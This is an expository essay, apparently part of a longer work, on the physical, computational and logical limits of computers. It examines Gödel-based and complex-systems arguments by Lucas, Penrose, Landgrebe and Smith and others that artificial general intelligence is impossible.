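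Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving electric charge without losing information gave off much less heat than *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2. But in practice any computer makes errors, and removing them requires erasure.

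Computers also have a maximum speed. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann divided the energy equivalent of a mass, *mc*<sup>2</sup>, by Planck's constant, *h*. For one kilogram this gives about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* instead uses a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy *E* needs at least *h*/4*E* seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state. Since every logical operation involves such a change, a computer can perform at most 4*E*/*h* operations a second. For one kilogram, which is equivalent to 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, the limit is about 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. This is four times Bremermann's figure, so, as with Carnot, correcting the argument changed the conclusion little.

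Lloyd argues that the constants of nature are enough to establish the limits of computers, in answer to his own objection that nobody can know the limits of technologies that do not exist yet. The limit is the same for every design, because if many processors share the energy, each runs correspondingly slower.

No one should expect to build a computer that reaches the limit. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly the output of the Sun. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers this to about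 10<sup>39</sup> for a machine that works serially.

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, but nobody can measure how much it computes, because nobody knows which of its physical processes matter for thinking. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations a second, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers, are enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> are necessary. These figures differ by a factor of a million, and both are one person's judgement.

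Even this much uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with Lloyd's limit. If each floating-point operation counts as 10,000 elementary operations, Carlsmith's high figure implies that the brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>25</sup> elementary operations a second. A kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10<sup>15</sup> times as many. Landauer's bound is closer to the estimates for the brain, since at body temperature the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. But brains are subject to this bound too, and a machine can use more power. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

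If Carlsmith's lower figure is right, machines are already fast enough to match a person. One H100, an AI chip that Nvidia has sold since 2022, performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations a second at reduced precision and draws up to 700 watts. In that case, the chip falls short of a person because of its memory or software, and a bound on energy or speed can't show how good the software could become.

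### Searches that take too long

Physical limits matter for problems whose solutions must be found among a vast number of possibilities. Suppose an engineer has 400 switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 7 is on or switch 52 is off", and wants a setting that meets them all. There are 2<sup>400</sup> settings, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed no more than about 10<sup>120</sup> operations since it began, so no machine will ever try all the settings.

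The engineer therefore needs a shortcut, but her problem is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every list of this kind in polynomial time, including any that an AI system might devise.

Many lists are still easy to solve, because their conditions have structure that a program can exploit. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve lists with hundreds of thousands of switches. The engineer may also find a good setting by luck, and she can then check it quickly.

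Often an approximate answer will do. If a direct road is never longer than a detour, a program can quickly find a round trip through a list of cities that is at most twice as long as the shortest one. It first finds the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. This network is no longer than the best round trip, because removing one stage from that trip leaves a network that still connects every city. A route that follows each road of the network once in each direction is therefore at most twice as long as the best round trip, and going straight to the next new city instead of revisiting one never makes the route longer. Better methods guarantee a ratio below two. For some other NP-hard problems, however, even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard.

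People depend on easy cases and approximations too. Most people can draw a fairly short round trip through a set of points by eye. But when asked for the longest path instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next, according to the AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021). A machine does not have to solve NP-hard problems in general to match people, because people have never done so.

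### Predicting the world from inside it

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intellect which knew every force and the position of every object at one moment could calculate the entire future. Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that no device inside the universe could do this reliably, even if the laws of physics leave nothing to chance.

Wolpert defines a device very broadly, as something with a setup, which includes the question and everything its user tells it, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device can infer the answer to a question if some setup guarantees that its conclusion will be correct. Wolpert showed that for every device there is a yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer. One example is whether its own conclusion will be "no", since either answer is wrong.

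The same argument works when the question is about the later state of the world instead of the device itself. Suppose a computer displays its prediction at noon. For every state the universe could be in at noon with "yes" on the display, the laws of physics determine the state at six o'clock. Let *S* be the collection of these six o'clock states. The computer must predict whether the universe at six o'clock will be outside *S*. If it displays "yes", the universe will be in *S*, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside *S*. Either answer is wrong, however long the computer has had to calculate, and even if someone has typed the correct answer into its program.

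The proof does not depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it would apply even to a device that could solve the halting problem. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the results as limits on what a physical agent can be sure to predict, observe, control or remember.

However, for every question, some possible device can infer the answer. A bystander who looks at the display at noon will know whether the universe is going to be in *S*. Wolpert writes that the limits are often irrelevant because people usually want answers to particular questions, not to all of them. A weather service, for example, doesn't need its computer to predict the computer's own output.

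### Impossibility results in the AI literature

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list 44 named results that they consider important for AI. Fifteen rest wholly or partly on limits of deduction, the family that includes the halting problem and Rice's theorem. Another four rest on intractability alone. The remaining 25 have other grounds, such as data that fit several explanations equally well, or criteria that cannot all be satisfied at once. Apart from Wolpert's work, the survey does not go into physical limits, because Brcic and Yampolskiy find them "quite loose" or too specific.

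The fifteen are not all independent discoveries. For example, "uncontainability", the claim that no program can always recognise in advance whether a superintelligence will harm people, follows from Rice's theorem. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark a few of the fifteen as unproved, including the claim that nobody can explain certain decisions of an AI system both accurately and comprehensibly.

None of the 44 results shows that machines must fall short of human intelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy assume that intelligent behaviour is computable, so their list cannot be expected to show otherwise. They are mainly concerned with safety, and conclude that nobody can prove an AI system safe with complete certainty, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

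The limits on every computer are the most secure ones available. The halting theorem and Wolpert's result are proven, and the bounds on energy and speed are as reliable as the physics behind them. NP-hardness is a little less secure because it restricts machines only if the conjecture that P ≠ NP is true. But these limits establish very little about AGI because they lie far above anything people are known to do. Some philosophers, however, argue from Gödel's theorem that mathematicians can exceed them.

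These limits refute some of the grander claims about superintelligence. No machine could know everything or solve every precisely stated problem. Yampolskiy defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. If learning included answering questions infallibly, Wolpert's computer would not meet this definition, because the bystander can answer a question that the computer cannot. Yampolskiy partly avoids this problem by limiting AGI to abilities that an agent can learn efficiently.

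Such refutations matter to anyone whose plans depend on perfection. A superintelligence could not certify the safety of every program that might be written. Brcic and Yampolskiy also cite a proof that no computer can forecast an economy perfectly if the people in it know the computer's forecasting program. But these results do not rule out a machine that is right about most of the programs people actually write, or one that forecasts the economy better than any economist.

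## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds exceed machines

The halting theorem shows that there is something no computer can do, but not that people can do it. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas wanted to show both, and he explained in *Minds, Machines, and Gödel* (1996) that this was why he had argued from Gödel's theorem instead of Turing's. His original article, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), claimed that for every machine there is a truth of arithmetic that the machine cannot produce and a person can. If he was right, people differ from every possible computer, and we can know this without a theory of intelligence.

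### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, specified exactly enough that a program can check whether a given text is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it slightly in 1936. The strengthened theorem shows that no consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic can prove or disprove every statement of arithmetic.

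Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so he could number them, much as a computer stores text as a binary number. The claim that one number encodes a proof of the statement encoded by another is then a claim of arithmetic. For any such system *F*, Gödel could therefore write an arithmetical statement *G*(*F*), now called its Gödel sentence, that means in effect "*F* does not prove this statement".

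Suppose *F* proved *G*(*F*). That proof can be verified by a calculation in *F*, so *F* would also prove that the proof exists. That is the negation of *G*(*F*), so *F* would be inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*(*F*), which is what *G*(*F*) means, so *G*(*F*) is true.

*F* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if *F* is consistent, then *G*(*F*)". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove *G*(*F*), which is impossible if *F* is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. For example, if *F* is consistent, a program that lists the theorems of *F* one after another and stops at "0 = 1" will run forever, but *F* cannot prove that it will.

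### Lucas's argument

Lucas reasoned as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of starting assumptions and kinds of operation, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system *F*.
2. If *F* is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce *G*(*F*) as true.
3. A human mathematician can see that *G*(*F*) is true.
4. Therefore no machine can do everything that a human mind can do.

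Premise 1 is nearly a definition of a computer, and premise 2 is Gödel's theorem. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which has to hold for any machine that someone claims is a mathematician's equal, not only for the small systems in logic textbooks.

An engineer can add *G*(*F*) to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine has its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically follows a finite rule, so it corresponds to another formal system, with yet another Gödel sentence. Lucas compared this to the whole numbers, where for every number there is a larger one but no number is larger than all of them. He described the debate as a game in which the mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, has to name a machine first and "the mind always has the last word".

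His conclusion is narrower than it may sound. He expected machines to outdo people in many respects, and he called the question they cannot answer niggling and even trivial. He also allowed that engineers might one day build something so complicated that it had a mind of its own, though he would no longer call it a machine. This exception does not cover digital computers, because a computer's program and input determine its behaviour however complicated the program is.

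### Turing's reply

Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", where he called it the mathematical objection. He accepted that every machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. But he replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. He also argued that someone who outwits a machine has beaten only that one. As Lucas quotes him, there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines", and another machine might well answer correctly.

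Lucas replied that beating one machine at a time is enough. If a mind is a machine, it is some particular machine, and he claimed he could beat any machine a mechanist named. He needed to show only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better.

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas answered that the usual rules of logic allow any statement to be derived from a single contradiction, whereas people do not assert just anything, and they take something back when they notice a contradiction. He regarded human inconsistencies as occasional malfunctions, and thought that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still have a Gödel sentence.

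He was partly right about that. A program can list statements and later cross some of them off. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends Gödel's theorems to such systems, counting only the statements that eventually stay on the list. But to see that the Gödel sentence of such a system is true, a person would have to know that those remaining statements are consistent, which is much harder to know than the consistency of a few axioms.

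### Knowing the system and knowing that it is consistent

A mathematician who follows Gödel's proof learns only that *G*(*F*) is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that too. To conclude that *G*(*F*) is true, which *F* cannot prove if it is consistent, she has to know that *F* is consistent. Few people doubt that elementary arithmetic is consistent, but a system that matched everything a mathematician can do would be far larger, and experts have been wrong about much smaller ones. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the logical system on which Gottlob Frege had tried to base arithmetic.

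Lucas was aware of the difficulty and answered that the mechanist has declared the machine equal to a mind, so the machine is consistent if people are. He held that people may assume they are consistent, apart from their mistakes, because otherwise thinking would be pointless. Gödel's second theorem rules out a formal proof of consistency from inside the system, but not an informal argument for it.

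A machine can have informal grounds for a belief as well. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) distinguishes two parts of a mathematician's work, choosing what to presuppose and deriving results from it. The first is fallible and follows no exact calculus, but the article sees no reason why a machine could not do it. A program could report the consistency of its own axioms as a well-supported conjecture without claiming to have proved it. Lucas has no proof either, so he can count as seeing the truth of the Gödel sentence only if informal grounds are enough, and in that case they are enough for the program too.

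The mathematician also needs a full description of *F* to write down *G*(*F*), and she has to know that it describes a machine equal to herself. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Lucas's game requires the mechanist to name the machine, but some program could be equal to a given mathematician even if nobody can ever identify it. At most, Lucas's argument shows that she cannot know both that a particular program is consistent and that it produces exactly what she can prove.

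### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first concluded that human mathematicians do not discover truths by a procedure they could know to be sound, meaning that it yields only truths. They could still be using a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound. To exclude that possibility, Penrose held that mathematicians' procedures "ought all to be knowable" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it*, 2020). This is a claim about how human thought works, and it is not obvious, since people recognise faces and grammatical sentences without being able to say how.

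His later argument tries to do without this claim. It starts from "the assumption that I am *F*", which Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, quotes, and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that the system *F* captures every method by which I can establish mathematical truths.
2. I know that my methods are sound, so on this supposition *F* is sound.
3. Let *F*′ be *F* with the supposition "I am *F*" as an extra assumption. If the supposition is true, *F*′ is sound as well.
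4. A sound system is consistent, so on this supposition I can conclude that *G*(*F*′) is true.
5. But *F*′ proves everything that I can conclude on this supposition, so it proves *G*(*F*′), which no consistent *F*′ can do.
6. Therefore I am not *F*, whichever system *F* is.

Here the mathematician only has to suppose that she is *F*, not discover it. The argument now depends mainly on step 2. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that believing one's own methods are sound is enough to produce a contradiction, whether or not one is a machine. If he is right, the argument refutes step 2 but not the supposition in step 1. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, the philosopher Peter Koellner argues that the argument probably has unresolvable logical problems even if one grants that people are sound.

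Gödel was more cautious than Lucas and Penrose about what his theorem shows. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every Turing machine or there is a truth of arithmetic that nobody can ever prove. He was convinced that the mind is superior, but Lucas and Penrose claimed to have proved it.

Excluding the second possibility requires showing that people could in principle solve every problem in arithmetic. So far, people have struggled even with very simple programs. Mathematicians did not finish proving which Turing machines with two symbols and five states stop on a blank tape until 2024. Whether a certain six-state machine stops depends on a problem about numbers that nobody knows how to solve. Perhaps people could solve all such problems given unlimited time, but nobody can establish this without knowing how people do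 mathematics. The argument therefore depends on a theory of intelligence, which Lucas hoped to do without.

Penrose conjectured that the brain uses quantum processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, contrary to the common view that the physics of the brain is computable. Gödel's theorem is a reason to look for such processes only if one already accepts that mathematicians surpass every machine. Most philosophers and logicians do not find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fully convincing, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), but they disagree about where the mistake lies.

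### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use Gödel's method to prove a more restricted result, that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. The systems they consider may answer a question or abstain by saying "don't know". A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. A group of people *trust* it if they all assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem of the relevant kind, the system has some chance of solving it too.

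The proof is simplest for a system *A* that always finishes in a finite time. Someone uses *A* to write a program *R* that, like *Q* in the diagonal argument, runs for ever if *A* answers that *R* always stops, and otherwise stops at once. That answer would be wrong, so an accurate *A* never gives it, and *R* stops. Anyone who trusts *A* to be accurate can use this proof to conclude that *R* stops, but *A* has to answer "don't know".

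Developers could retrain *A* to recognise *R*, but someone could then write a new *R* for the retrained system. The result also holds when time is limited. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that anyone who trusts the system can briefly prove does not stop within *T* steps, but an accurate system needs almost *T* steps to reach the same answer. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove versions for planning and for finding paths through networks. Another version requires the system only to be roughly calibrated. If its probability of answering "halts" is always within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts, it must still abstain on some program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

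These are worst-case results, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also do not claim to separate people from AI systems in general. They avoid Lucas's difficulty by making his disputed premise a condition of the theorem, so the people who trust *A* assume that it is accurate and do not have to establish this. Their proof that *R* stops depends on that assumption, and if *A* is not accurate, *R* may run for ever.

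The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding. A system fails it if there is even one problem that some human can provably solve and the system never can. No individual meets this standard, since everyone is unable to solve some problems that others have solved. Mathematicians also rely on one another even though they all make mistakes. An AI system that was wrong as rarely as a careful mathematician would not count as accurate under the main theorem, so the theorem does not rule it out.

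### Two claimed proofs that AGI is impossible

Max Schlereth claimed in 2025 to have proved that AGI is impossible, if AGI means an algorithm that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. He calls his theorem the infinite choice barrier. Let π be an algorithm that gives an answer π(*x*) to every problem *x* in some infinite collection, and let Φ(*x*) be the best answer. The theorem is that for every margin ε > 0 there is a problem *x* for which

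Loss(π(*x*), Φ(*x*)) ≥ ε,

where the loss is a measure of how far the algorithm's answer is from the best one. The proof appeals to Rice's theorem. Whether an algorithm stays within ε of the best answer on every problem is a property of its behaviour, so no program can decide which algorithms have this property. Schlereth infers that no algorithm has it.

That inference is invalid. Many programs square numbers, although no program can perfectly test whether any given program does. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that at least one algorithm has, so if Schlereth's conclusion were true, the theorem from which he derives it would not apply.

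The conclusion is still true for some collections of problems. For example, every algorithm fails on some instance of the halting problem. But people are not known to solve every instance either, so Schlereth needs a separate reason to think that people can do more than algorithms. He argues that an algorithm cannot form a concept outside its fixed set of symbols and rules, whereas Einstein went beyond Newton's physics when he gave up absolute time.

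Einstein, however, explained relativity in ordinary German and familiar mathematical notation. A new concept can be a new arrangement of old symbols, and a computer with fixed rules can write and run programs that follow different rules. Schlereth simply assumes that Einstein did something no algorithm could do. He adds that people decide non-computable problems, although they may be wrong. An algorithm that is allowed to make mistakes can decide such problems too, if only by guessing.

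*AGI is Mathematically Impossible 2*, a sequel announced by ICBTheory, argues that in problems where extreme outcomes are common enough, more information increases uncertainty, so an AI system never settles on an answer. If this is a property of the information, it applies equally to a person who has to learn from it.

In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) define AGI differently, as the ability to make innovations in some field that unlock functional capabilities previously unknown there. They claim to prove formally that no algorithm can demonstrate a capability that was "not already present in the initial algorithm itself". They conclude that an AI model can only use and recombine the capabilities it already has, and so cannot be truly creative.

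The claimed theorem concerns what is new to the algorithm, whereas the definition concerns what is new to a field. A short program that lists every proof in a formal system will eventually print proofs that no mathematician has thought of. These proofs are new to mathematics, even though in one sense they were present from the start, because the axioms and rules determine them.

Mappouras and Rossides equate AGI with human-level intelligence, so they assume that people have the creativity they deny to algorithms. For this to set people apart, human inventions must contain something that was not already in the inventor. The inventor might have got it from experience, but a learning algorithm also takes in outside data and gains from them something that the initial algorithm lacked. If recombining what came from outside is not creative when an algorithm does it, it is hard to see why it should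 be when an inventor does.

Mappouras and Rossides's proof and Schlereth's proof are both less well established than the theorems of Gödel and Turing, which logicians have examined for about ninety years and verified with proof-checking software. The first appears in a preprint from December 2025, and the second misuses Rice's theorem in its central step.

### Applying a proof to people

One well-known retort to Lucas is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserted it consistently, he would be asserting a falsehood. Everyone else can see that it is true and consistently assert it, and so can a suitable computer program, but nobody would conclude from this that Lucas lacked general intelligence.

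The same reasoning gives a test for any proof that machines cannot have general intelligence because there is some task they cannot do. If people cannot do the task either, the proof would show that they lack general intelligence too, so it does not separate machines from people. A proof based on the halting problem, which no algorithm can decide for every program, fails this test unless someone can show that people can.

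If people can do the task, a proof that machines cannot do it must fail at some step when applied to people. Anyone who relies on the proof must then explain why that step holds for machines but not for people. In Lucas's argument, that step is the first premise, that everything the machine can produce as true belongs to some formal system. Lucas denied that this is true of people, and his only reason was that they can see the truth of every such system's Gödel sentence.

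A proof that fails the test may still establish a real limit, as Panigrahy and Sharan's does for anyone who hopes to build a perfectly reliable verifier. Nor does the proof's failing the test show that machines can match people, because there may be some other task that people can perform and no algorithm can. Landgrebe and Smith believe that behaving like a person in an open-ended environment is such a task.

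## The argument that the human mind cannot be modelled

People recognise faces, get jokes and drive to work without being able to say how, so it may seem that nobody can tell a computer how to do these things either. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued along these lines from the 1960s on. Most AI researchers then wrote programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and some had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. Dreyfus thought they had misunderstood what skill is. A good driver sees what the situation calls for and responds without looking up rules, relying on her body, her aims and a great deal of common sense that she has never put into words. Dreyfus held that nobody could write all this down as rules.

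Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time. No computer became world chess champion by 1967, and nobody managed to turn common sense into a list of rules. Researchers later made much better progress with programs that learn from examples, because nobody has to write down how to recognise a face. Dreyfus granted in 1992 that such methods could capture some of what he considered essential to expertise, and in 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over". But a trained network is still a computer program that works entirely by calculation. Dreyfus's argument was at most a reason to think that nobody could write an intelligent program by hand, not that no such program could exist.

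### Landgrebe and Smith's premises

Landgrebe and Smith mean their argument to cover programs that learn as well as those that people write. In outline, it is this:

1. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
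4. A machine can reproduce what a complex system does only if somebody has an adequate model of the whole system.
5. Therefore no machine can reproduce human intelligence, and AGI is impossible.

A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, takes in energy from outside and never settles into equilibrium. Its parts change how other parts behave, and new parts arrive while old ones disappear, so even the list of states it could be in keeps changing. Organisms, economies and the weather are all complex in this sense. A language model with billions of parameters is complicated, but Landgrebe and Smith call it a logic system, because explicit equations capture its behaviour. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare the best imitation of the mind that a computer could produce to a weather forecast, which imitates the weather only in part.

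An earlier version of the argument concerned conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) treated the ability to converse on any subject as necessary for AGI. They argued that no machine could acquire it, because what someone says next can depend on everything said so far and on much that is left unsaid, and because people use language in endlessly varied ways. They expressly set consciousness aside and asked only whether machines could interpret complex texts and take part in dialogue.

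Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT (*In Our Own Image*, 2024). They wrote that it was impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, reviewed the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) and suggests that ChatGPT arguably gives such replies, though without understanding them. Landgrebe and Smith insist that nothing has changed, because a chatbot computes likely continuations of a text and knows nothing about the world. That may be so, but in 2019 they had predicted a failure of performance. Chatbots still fail in some conversations, but they do far better than one would expect if, as Landgrebe and Smith argued, machines could succeed only in highly restricted settings.

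### Ergodicity and learning from the past

Landgrebe and Smith give premise 3 a mathematical form with the concept of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling one fair die a million times gives an average very close to 3.5, and so does rolling a million dice once. Suppose that *x* is the starting state of a system, *T* is the rule that moves it forward one step, and *f* is the quantity of interest. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that if the system is ergodic, then for almost every starting state

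lim<sub>*n*→∞</sub> (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*T*<sup>*k*</sup>*x*) = E[*f*],

where the sum runs over the first *n* steps and E[*f*] is the average over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The exact definition is that the possible states do not divide into separate regions, each with a positive probability, that the system can never leave once it is inside.

Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with 100 dollars and tosses a fair coin each round. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her wealth therefore changes by a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of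 about 5%.

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 dollars. Their average is 110.25 dollars, but three players out of four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the average is about 13,000 dollars, while a player with fifty heads and fifty tails has 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for the high average. A player who knew only that average would badly misjudge her own likely result.

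Landgrebe and Smith object to machine learning on the grounds that its standard guarantees apply only if later cases come from the same source as the training examples. They hold that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so new situations will always include some that the training data did not cover. Even excellent results in training and testing would then not guarantee that a system will perform well in the future.

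The conclusion about guarantees is correct whenever the source of the data changes, but non-ergodicity alone does not produce such a change. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 30% of the time. Somebody draws one at random and tosses it for ever. Over many draws, half of all tosses are heads, but in any single run the proportion tends towards 70% or 30%, so the process is non-ergodic. A learner who has seen many runs can still do well on a new one. After three heads in a row, for instance, the chance that the coin favours heads is 93%. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) analyses such mixtures and concludes that a network trained well on them must learn to use the beginning of a sequence to predict the rest.

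A program can also learn to win Peters's gamble. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards, usually aims to maximize expected reward, and *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) warns that this can produce a strategy that loses in the long run. In Peters's gamble, the expected reward is highest if the player stakes everything each round. If she stakes only a quarter of her wealth, heads multiplies her total by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. One of each multiplies it by 1.0125, so she typically gains about 0.6% a round. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a program that finds a winning strategy for the gamble by learning to transform its returns so that a good average also means good long-run growth.

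Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is too simple to generalise from, because real complex systems lack recurrent patterns. If they mean that such systems have no patterns at all, this is clearly false. Their own example is a bottle of water, whose molecules they say move ergodically while it stands undisturbed but not while somebody heats it. Yet people can predict quite well when heated water will boil. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule, but few people want to. To defeat a learner, a change would have to make everything it has learned irrelevant, and non-ergodicity does not imply such a drastic change.

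### Simulating a brain

Some physicists and philosophers reply that a brain is a physical object and that a computer can simulate any physical object. The second claim is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. The Church–Turing thesis is only about calculation, but in 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He showed that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, and described a universal quantum computer that could.

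The argument has three steps. A brain is a finite physical system. Physical laws determine how its state changes, and in quantum mechanics the state of an isolated system after a time *t* results from applying

*U*(*t*) = *e*<sup>−*iHt*/ħ</sup>

to its present state, where *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions of all its parts and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A universal quantum computer can carry out this calculation as precisely as anyone likes. In principle, then, a computer could do whatever a brain does.

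Landgrebe and Smith answer, correctly, that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and not a theorem. Their main reply is that the simulation would need *H*, the initial state of some 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a description or could make the measurements. If anything, this understates the difficulty. Even if each particle had only two possible states, an ordinary computer would need 2 to the power of 10<sup>26</sup> numbers to record their joint quantum state exactly, and under quantum mechanics nobody can discover the unknown state of a single system by measuring it.

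So nobody is going to copy a brain particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They therefore claim much less than Lucas and Penrose, who held that no program could match the mind. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is compatible with such a program existing, and implies only that nobody can obtain it. This is a limit on what people can find out, and it limits machines only if people cannot get the program in some other way.

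Intelligence also probably does not depend on such detail. The exact state of a person's brain changes at every moment, and a cup of coffee changes it considerably, but the person remains intelligent. The philosopher Jonathan Simon compares brains to hurricanes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). Forecasters cannot say days ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a typical one. Similarly, a program might have human-level intelligence without making the same choices as any particular person.

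Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system. But the person whose brain is simulated cannot predict an open environment either. If the simulation received the same sights and sounds, it would respond as well as she does, and AGI in Landgrebe and Smith's sense requires no more than that.

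### Universal approximation

Another reply to Landgrebe and Smith appeals to mathematics instead of physics. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that even a very simple kind of neural network can approximate any continuous function. Such a network turns a list of numbers *x* into the output

*g*(*x*) = *C* · σ(*Ax* + *b*),

where *A*, *b* and *C* are tables of adjustable parameters and σ is a fixed function that the network applies to each number in between. Let *f* be any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and let ε be any margin of error above zero. As long as σ is continuous and not a polynomial, there is a network of this form, with enough units in the middle, whose output is everywhere within ε of *f*(*x*).

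It is easy to see why with one input and one output. If σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, each unit in the middle can add a step up or down at some input value. Enough small steps can follow any continuous curve as closely as required. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what they do, some network should approximate it that closely.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem does not guarantee that training on finite data will find the right parameters. They are right, so the theorem does not prove that AGI is achievable. They also object that the theorem covers only fixed functions over a bounded range, whereas people face situations that are open-ended and change. They add that there may be no stable function for the network to approximate.

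These other objections are weaker. A fixed function can model a person whose answer to the same question changes, say after a quarrel, if its input includes everything that has happened to her so far. Block's imaginary machine used a fixed table of this sort. If her answer depends partly on chance, the function can give probabilities instead. The input is also limited, because a person can see and hear only so much in a lifetime. The difficulty is finding a network of manageable size, and a theorem showing that some network exists is little help with that.

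### Whether building requires understanding

Universal approximation does not settle whether anyone will ever obtain the program, and neither does Deutsch's principle, even if it is true. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody will, because they hold that a machine can do what people do only if somebody can model the whole human system (premise 4). They support this premise with evidence from neurology and psychiatry that diseases or drugs that disturb only part of the brain can badly impair a person's thinking. They argue that intelligent behaviour therefore requires the whole system.

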